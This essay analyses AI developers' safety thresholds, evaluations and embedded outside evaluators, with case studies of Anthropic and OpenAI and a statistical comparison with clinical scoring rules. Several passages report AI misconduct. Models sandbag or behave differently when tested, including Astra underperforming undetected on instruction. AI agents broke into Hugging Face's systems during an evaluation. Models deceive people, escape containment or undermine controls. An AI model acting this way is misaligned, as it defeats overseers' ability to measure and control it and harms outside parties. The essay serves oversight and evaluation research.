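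Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) quantified the upper level. It estimated that computing power for training had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training added a factor of 3. The product is about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year meant roughly a 1,000-fold increase. The estimates were rough, and one was informal, but an outsider could dispute each figure, and the years used for comparison were fixed.

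Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the comparison with 2018–2024 and left out the lower level. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. The timing looks bad, but crossing the lower level would mainly have required better security and a written case about the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 also has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, and Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on that risk.

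In April, Anthropic explained that its February wording could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. It had meant doubling progress, which is harder because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the results. The new wording excluded this easier way to cross the threshold but added another, replacing all research staff. The company announced that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges in its changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

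The most important of these was probably the comparison. Anyone can try to measure how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but the company has to estimate how fast it would be improving now without AI's help, because nobody can observe that. A higher estimate makes a doubling harder to reach.

The July revision dealt with the case where progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI tools restored it. The pace is then double what the company would have expected, so the threshold as worded in April could count as crossed. The July wording rules this out because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect any. That is sensible, and the fixed comparison in version 2.2 would have given the same answer. But if AI doubles the pace of research, its capabilities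 have changed a lot, even if other factors are slowing the field down.

Each revision has a plausible reason, and not all of them made the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic published and explained the changes. The suspicion remains because Anthropic, whose own models might cross the threshold, revised it three times in five months while those models were getting closer to it. The company could address much of that suspicion by applying the old and new definitions to the same model and publishing both results.

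The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and proposes that companies honour the thresholds they would have written a few years ago. Its imagined 2020 policy includes thresholds for a model that appears to deceive people and one that breaks out of containment in a toy experiment. According to the essay, models have since done or nearly done both. The exercise helps guard against gradually getting used to danger, but anyone who writes a 2020 threshold today already knows which ones models have crossed, so it works better as a reason to write thresholds down now.

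### Weak tests and moving baselines

Bringing out what a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation, takes skill and effort. Testers may let the model reason in writing before it answers, or let it try many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. A tester who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success, yet both could truthfully report that they had run the test.

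In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked both of these basic techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others, and, in one area, used tests not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk.

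Anthropic disclosed all of this voluntarily, and a three-day delay hardly matters. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility. The new version of the policy dropped the sixfold margin and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that rushing tests makes them worse, which may be true. But when a company falls short of its own rule and then relaxes it, outsiders can't tell whether it is learning from experience or gaming the rule.

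Developers can have good reasons to replace a test. Anthropic thought its new autonomy tests were better than the old ones, and developers have to retire tests that every model passes. But a developer could also retire a test because its next model was about to pass it. It could help outsiders tell the difference by running the old and new tests on the same generation of models and publishing both sets of scores.

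A developer can also make a model look harmless by its choice of baseline. Anthropic's version 2.2 compared what an attacker could do with a model's help against what the same attacker could do with online resources from 2023. Anthropic fixed the year to measure how much risk the current generation of models was creating. A claim of low marginal risk instead compares a model with those that other developers have already released, so its baseline moves.

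Suppose that attackers have a 5% chance of success, that each new model raises it by two percentage points over the best rival, and that companies accept any increase below three. After ten releases, all of which pass, the chance is 25%, and no company has found its own model dangerous. This can happen without bad faith if two competitors keep using each other's models as the baseline.

Version 3.4 has some protection against this. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the overall danger is high, it must also report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. These rules make Anthropic's use of the marginal risk argument visible, but they don't limit how far total risk can rise.

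Models may also underperform or behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing only the finished model is not enough.

### Fixing the rules and letting outsiders in

The transplant cases suggest starting with inputs that require little judgment. For AI, these include the exact model version, the number of attempts, the computing power used and a full log of each run. Objective inputs still need auditors and penalties. In 2013, for example, Germany made it a crime to deliberately file false reports about transplant patients.

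Pre-registration, a practice from clinical trials, would deal with several of the other ways to game a trigger. Before testing a model, the developer would give an outside party the list of tests, the pass marks, the elicitation methods and a rule for borderline or unfinished tests. Anthropic's objection that good tests change too quickly has much less force against a list fixed a few weeks before each round of testing than against one fixed for years. Pre-registration suits a count especially well because, once these items are fixed, the finding follows from the results. With a risk model, the developer would also have to register the formula, the experts' names and the method of combining their answers.

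An outsider could also hold the tests and keep them secret, so that the developer can't train a model on the questions or quietly drop the ones the model would pass. But the developer can still control what the public learns. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails and the model's written reasoning. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

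Since then, both companies have let evaluators work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six people and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to know how tests can mislead, to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially.

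Anthropic can black out parts of METR's reports, though. METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the subject of the threshold that the company had kept revising. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

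METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silence, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and a second opinion would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

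OpenAI's programme began a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each group works within an agreed scope to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the projects are directly relevant to gaming. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce is therefore examining the choice of tests as well as the scores. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, from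 training through to use inside OpenAI. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so OpenAI can't narrow the inquiry in secret.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. An agreed scope still allows a familiar kind of gaming, because a developer that helps decide what evaluators examine has some say in choosing the tests.

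Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company's staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic has a similar rule for formal reviews of its Risk Reports, which excludes reviewers with family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.

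Gyges wrote a month before METR's access began, and the November report shows that evaluators can at least tell the public when a company withholds evidence, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Apollo Research, which does this work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold. Such an evaluator could expose a weak test or a redrawn threshold, but the developer would still decide whether to add safeguards.

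## What happened when frontier models came near their thresholds?

Developers had to make that decision publicly at least three times between May 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic made it for biological weapons and later for automated AI research, and OpenAI made it for cyberattacks. Three cases are too few to estimate a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate, but the dates and later evidence suggest whether each company acted too early or too late.

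### Anthropic and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's responses.

Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, because its models had come close to the threshold and its tests couldn't establish whether any had crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this position a "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still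 ambiguous.

The trial of 153 novices that Parry and colleagues describe used AI models from mid-2025, so it is some of the best evidence on whether the precaution was necessary. Novices with AI did no better than those without it, which suggests a false alarm. But the percentages imply that only nine people completed all three main tasks, four with AI and five without, which is too few to rule out even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also tested laboratory skill but not other skills, such as planning.

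By September 2026 Anthropic had a firmer view. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If the 2025 models lacked the first ability, the safeguards came at most about 16 months early, which is a tolerable error for protection that takes time to build and improve.

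Anthropic describes the burden on its own operations as reasonable. The burden on users became much larger with Fable 5, when the classifiers blocked nearly all biology questions. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking competitors to accept the same burden.

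The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which lasted eleven months and which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company hadn't noticed it earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though no higher than "low". A better trigger could not have prevented this, because Anthropic had already decided that it needed the filters but failed to run them everywhere.

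### OpenAI and Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra. It based this conclusion on tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments, and announced it the next day. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence, because Astra might have seen the answers to ExploitBench in training, which made its perfect score inconclusive. On the replacement set of 20 newer flaws, OpenAI found that Astra produced working attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. This was more informative than a high score because the Critical threshold is about finding unknown flaws, while ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known ones.

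The expert-led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system most closely matched the ability described in the threshold. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold. The company had gone from suspecting that the model had this ability to demonstrating it in under four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out the Critical level, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules |
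| 18 August | Reports that its largest planned training run is on hold and that many Astra workloads remain paused |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

OpenAI had already completed most of its response by the time it reached its firm conclusion. If its rule had required proof that the model was at the Critical level, the company could have trained and used Astra under the weaker rules for another 25 days. Because the rule treated "cannot rule out" as enough, OpenAI responded earlier and could release the model just two days after confirming the danger.

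The downsides are harder to attribute to the trigger, because OpenAI was also responding to an accident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved. After the accident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks. It would presumably have done so without any finding about Astra. Because of the finding, OpenAI also applied the strictest security rules to all Astra work and monitored the model more closely.

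OpenAI described the monitoring in August. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. After 7 August, the monitoring requirement covered all use of Astra with tools, but only reinforcement learning and evaluations for other strong models. OpenAI gave no total in dollars but wrote that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays".

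The safeguards also burdened customers, because extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, had full access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company had a commercial reason to keep the limits narrow.

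OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it didn't refuse would still have to get past the classifiers and account checks. OpenAI published no estimate of how often an attacker would get past every layer, so outsiders can't check its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

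The Critical rating was probably right, even though OpenAI generalised from two systems to "many". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that Astra's delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of cybersecurity concerns. If OpenAI made an error, it was probably acting too late. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, so whichever model broke into Hugging Face had no such rating. The harm was far below what the framework calls severe, so that model's rating may have been correct. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was then using for customers would have prevented the break-in.

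OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when testers told it to. Astra clearly did not hide its ability on ExploitBench, but after that finding, a low score from a later model would be less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

### Anthropic and automated research

In 2026 Anthropic and METR published several assessments of whether Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold, and they don't all agree. Anthropic would cross the threshold by building a model that could replace its research staff or by using AI to double the pace of progress.

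| Date in 2026 | Assessment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May | METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report | Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating |
| 14 August | Anthropic's second Risk Report, covering models up to 15 July | Risk low, and a speed-up of less than double |
| 5 November | METR's review of the second report | Risk low, but the threshold may already have been crossed |
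| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | The company has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

In the first dispute, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't justify such a confident rating, though it did not find that the models were dangerous. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, so the company had to rely more on measurements of how fast they were improving.

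In the public version of the August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

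The measurement is too rough for a gap of 0.03 to mean anything, yet that gap separates a crossed threshold from an uncrossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR appears to mean the doubling in Anthropic's policy, not a lower mark, because its calculation also compares the pace with a factor of two. Its two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

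Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. "Plausible" here therefore means less than likely.

METR published its broader assessment on the same day. The evaluators had interviewed staff and used about 11 weeks of later internal data, from mid-August to late October (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

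Mowshowitz also shows why outsiders could have missed the change. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models brings the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to sustain. A regulator that relied on public releases would have had worse data than the company for judging whether the threshold had been met.

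Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model didn't seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff and that the company did not consider the threshold met. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and thought it unlikely, though not certain, that the model could fully automate AI research. But it found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, and METR approved the final text.

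The next day, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus for a share sale worth roughly $58–64 billion at the proposed prices. Zinner quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that it has determined "that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

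The card and the filing can both be right, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's progress. The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. This rule is reasonable because measurements show a speed-up only after it has begun.

The earlier versions of the prospectus suggest that the lag had already made Anthropic late to notice an acceleration. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. By then it was also telling investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it declared that it had.

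The prospectus may have encouraged Anthropic to be candid. Under its safety policy, a company has reasons to delay announcing that it has crossed a threshold, but in a prospectus it has a reason to disclose the risk, because investors can sue over an important omission. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of a major safety finding from the prospectus.

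Anthropic's immediate response was modest. It told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its policy sets out plans for this threshold, such as keeping complete records of important development work, but doesn't require a pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had decided in August not to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. The November finding doesn't appear to have led Anthropic to sacrifice anything comparable to the weeks of training that OpenAI gave up.

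Anthropic probably recognised the threshold late, by weeks or a few months. Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted evidence. The main reason for doubt is that the estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier research may be slower. Anthropic's forecasts may also be wrong, which would make the finding a false alarm. Outsiders can't judge this, because Anthropic removed the forecasts from METR's report along with other evidence, and the filing omits which future models Anthropic expects and when.

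### The same cases under a strict count and a risk estimate

No developer used a strict count or published a risk limit in these three cases. The comparison below is therefore original analysis, with rules and limits chosen for illustration.

| Case | Strict count | Explicit risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, May 2025 | Acts, and keeps acting for nearly every later model | Acts or not depending on which experts supply the estimate |
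| Astra, August 2026 | Acts on 7 August if unfinished tests count as passes, and later if they don't | Acts on 7 August under any low limit |
| Automated research, July 2026 | Doesn't act, because 1.97 is below 2 | Acts for cheap safeguards but not for a pause |

For biology, suppose the rule had been "at least three of five quick tests". Models that pass most such tests would trigger it, so the rule would have given the same protection as Anthropic's precaution and been simpler to audit. But it would have hidden the ambiguity, because "four passes out of five" looks like proof of danger even though harmless models would also pass four. If the rule had also required success in a laboratory trial, Anthropic would have had to wait for a result that came too late to help.

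Astra shows a weakness of fixing the list of tests in advance. OpenAI built its set of newer flaws only after it began to worry that the model had seen the old answers. A strict count would have had to include the suspect score and exclude the better test until the next round. This would have done no harm here because both results supported the same conclusion. But if a model had only memorised the benchmark, the same rule would have caused a false alarm that the developer was not allowed to correct.

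The count does worst on automated research. By July, Anthropic's figures met neither of the two conditions. On 10 November, a rule based only on observed results might still not have triggered safeguards, depending on whether "about twice" counts as a pass. The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, a fivefold speed-up lasting three months, would not have been close to being met.

Explicit estimates would have had different problems. A trigger set at a 1% annual chance of a major epidemic would have switched on in April 2025, when o3 matched the virologists, based on the conditional forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel. That was shortly before Anthropic acted. The trigger would have switched off again under the second panel's lower forecast, even though the models had become more capable.

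For Astra, "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 60%. A low limit would have required action at either probability, so the missing number probably made little difference to the first response. The number would have mattered more for deciding how long to hold back the largest training run. A risk estimate might also have missed the earlier accident. Anterola and colleagues assign almost no harm to a model that stays inside the company, because they model criminals who misuse AI, not AI agents that break out of a test. An estimate built on their scenarios would have given OpenAI little reason to tighten its evaluations before the break-in at Hugging Face.

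For automated research, a probability would have been more useful than a yes or no. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the pace had at least doubled by the autumn was just under one half. It was presumably lower in July, since Anthropic's own central estimate was already below two and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. Suppose that complete records and outside review cost 2% of the harm they would prevent if the pace had doubled, and that a pause costs 50%. Records and review would then have been justified in July, months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. A pause would not have been justified in July, but by November the probability would have been so close to 50% that the decision depended on the evidence Anthropic redacted.

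## Can a count and a risk model be combined in one trigger?

A strict count and a risk estimate gave different answers in those three cases, but they are closely related because any required number of passes implies an action probability. A developer that chooses "at least three of five" has implicitly judged how bad a miss is.

### From a probability to a count

Take the five independent tests again, which 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass, and suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. The odds of danger are then 1 to 9. A dangerous model is four times as likely as a harmless one to pass a test, so each pass multiplies the odds by 4. Each fail divides them by 4. After two passes and three fails, the odds are

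1/9 × 4² × (1/4)³ = 1/36

The probability is 0.17% after one pass, 2.7% after two, 31% after three and 88% after four. If the action probability, above which safeguards are worth having, is 1%, the rule should be "at least two" passes. If it is 50%, the rule should be "at least four".

In general, let *O*₀ be the odds before testing, *O*ₐ the odds at the action probability, and *L*₊ and *L*₋ the likelihood ratios for a pass and a fail. The required count is the smallest whole number *k* for which

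*k* ≥ [ln(*O*ₐ / *O*₀) − *n* × ln *L*₋] / (ln *L*₊ − ln *L*₋)

The calculation can also start from a counting rule and work back to how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm. "At least three" suits any action probability between 2.7% and 31%, so a developer that uses it is treating a miss as between 2 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that requires all five passes is treating a false alarm as at least seven times as bad as a miss.

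These results depend on the starting probability, or prior, and on the tests being independent. The table shows how the chance of danger changes when either assumption is wrong.

| Passes | Prior 10% | Prior 1% | Prior 50% | Prior 10%, overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.25% | 20% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 3.9% | 80% | 15% |
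| 4 | 88% | 39% | 98% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 99.9% | 53% |

With an action probability of 1%, the right cut-off is three passes if the prior is 1%, and one pass if the prior is 50%. A rough judgement of the prior may be good enough, because "at least two" is right for any prior between about 4% and 39%. The range is this wide because changing one fail to a pass multiplies the odds by 16.

Overlap between tests is a bigger problem. The last column assumes the earlier correlation of 0.5, at which five tests are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and corrects for it roughly by taking the cube root of each combined likelihood ratio. High counts then raise the estimated probability less, and low counts lower it less. At an action probability of 50%, the trigger now requires all five passes, while at 1% even a model that fails every test stays just above the limit. A cautious developer that ignored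 the overlap would therefore clear models it should have protected.

### Points scores

The tests above count the same because they are equally informative. If some were more informative than others, each test should add its own amount to the log-odds. A points score replaces these amounts with simple numbers that people can add by hand. Statisticians usually create the score by dividing regression weights by a common unit and rounding the results.

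In the earlier example, the ideal weight for the laboratory study was about five times that of each of the three quizzes, so the study could be worth five points and each quiz one. At the 5% base rate used there, an action probability of 10% translates to a trigger of at least five points, and one of 1% to at least three. An auditor can check the total as easily as a count, and a model that passes only the laboratory study now scores higher than one that passes only the quizzes.

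Doctors use a points system called the Wells score when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A patient gets 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, and 3 more if the doctor thinks a lung clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. A fast heartbeat, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot are worth 1.5 points each. Coughing up blood and having cancer are worth 1 point each. *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* cites a large study that found clots in 1.3% of patients with low scores, 16.2% with moderate scores and 37.5% with high scores.

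The Wells score also has a simplified version that gives each of the seven items one point. *Distinct age‐adjusted D‐dimer threshold to rule out acute pulmonary embolism* classifies a patient with two or more points as having a high probability of a clot. Doctors can therefore use the same items as a weighted score or as a plain count.

### A score, a blood test and a scan

Doctors use the Wells score to estimate how likely a clot is before a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment left over when the body breaks down a clot. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Patients with a high score go straight to a CT scan, because even a low D-dimer result might not make a clot unlikely enough to rule out. The others have the blood test and need a scan only if their D-dimer is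 at least 500 micrograms per litre. This spares 20–30% of patients a scan, along with its radiation and injected dye.

Dutch researchers went further and used a count to set the cut-off for the blood test. Their rule, YEARS, keeps three Wells items: signs of a clot in the leg, coughing up blood, and the doctor's opinion that a lung clot is the most likely diagnosis. A patient with none of these needs a scan only if their D-dimer reaches 1,000, while the cut-off for a patient with one or more is 500.

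van der Hulle, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Simplified diagnostic management of suspected pulmonary embolism (the YEARS study)*, tested the rule on 3,465 patients in 12 hospitals. They found clots in 3.2% of patients with no items and 23% of those with at least one, so the odds were about nine times higher in the second group. That is why the second group needs a more reassuring blood result. Under YEARS, 48% of patients needed no scan, compared with 34% if doctors had used the Wells score and a fixed cut-off of 500. Among the 1,629 patients whom doctors managed without a scan and followed up, seven (0.43%) turned out to have a clot, and two of them died. Scans didn't catch everything either. Of the patients whom a scan had cleared, 0.84% developed a clot within three months.

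Other researchers have tried YEARS on patients whose prior risk of a clot was different. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues, 2025) studied it in general practice, where clots are rarer. *External validation of the YEARS diagnostic algorithm for suspected pulmonary embolism* (2020) applied it to the records of outpatients among whom clots were more common.

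| Study | Patients with a clot | Cleared without a scan | Clots among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Maanen and colleagues | 5.5% | 81% | 0.50% |
| van der Hulle and colleagues | 13% | 48% | 0.43% |
| *External validation of the YEARS diagnostic algorithm* | 22% | 43% | 1.2% |

The overall rates don't show that one group was at higher risk. All 17 missed clots in the last study were in patients with no YEARS items whose D-dimer was below 1,000 but above a stricter cut-off that depends on age. Of the 272 such patients, 6.3% had a clot. An AI developer that relaxes a pass mark for models it considers low-risk should likewise check the models that pass only because the mark was relaxed.

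A wrong prior can make a good rule unsafe. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled the records of 35,248 patients. One of the rules it tested, PERC, lets a doctor rule out a clot without a blood test if a low-risk patient meets none of eight criteria. Among people who had come to an emergency department on their own, 7% had a clot, as did 1.1% of those PERC cleared. Among patients referred by another doctor, 20% had a clot, as did 6.0% of those PERC cleared. PERC's sensitivity was no worse for the referred patients, at about 98% compared with 96%. The main difference was that many more of them had a clot to begin with.

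For AI, this means a count validated on last year's models may not be safe for this year's, even if the tests are just as accurate. If new models are more likely to be dangerous to begin with, the same clean result leaves a higher chance that the model is dangerous.

The cut-off must also change with the quality of the second test. Lucassen, Douma and colleagues (2010), in *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule*, modelled a quick D-dimer test that detects only 85% of clots. Doctors could safely rely on it only in patients with a Wells score below 2, which would have spared about 24% of patients a scan. An AI developer with a weak expert assessment should likewise rely on it for fewer models.

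### Proposals for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a similar division of labour. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Researchers would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the developer would mainly test whether models reach it, without needing a new risk estimate for every release.

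Karnofsky's tripwire criteria do this only roughly. An explicit risk limit would let companies hold different dangers to the same standard. Otherwise, a capability threshold for biology might allow far more risk than one for cyberattacks without anyone noticing. A company that sets its limit in advance also can't wait until it sees an estimate to decide how much risk is acceptable. But it has a reason to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

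One way to combine a count and a risk model is to let a high risk estimate trigger scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run deeper tests with outside evaluators. Other industries also use two limits. British regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for a member of the public near a nuclear plant, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

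Someone must also decide how many dangers a limit covers. American regulators allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer that allows a 1% risk each for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control has accepted a total risk of nearly 3%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because they are more closely related to the danger than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. It leaves open how developers should use different thresholds together.

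Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, would change the items. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* argues that terms such as "meaningfully improved assistance" are too vague to trigger anything reliably. It proposes replacing companies' capability levels with a standard list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs to do the dangerous thing. Google's tracked capability level for a model that can get around basic oversight is a step in this direction. If a skill really is necessary, its absence rules the danger out, so it makes a good item for a first screen, although the tests for it can be wrong.

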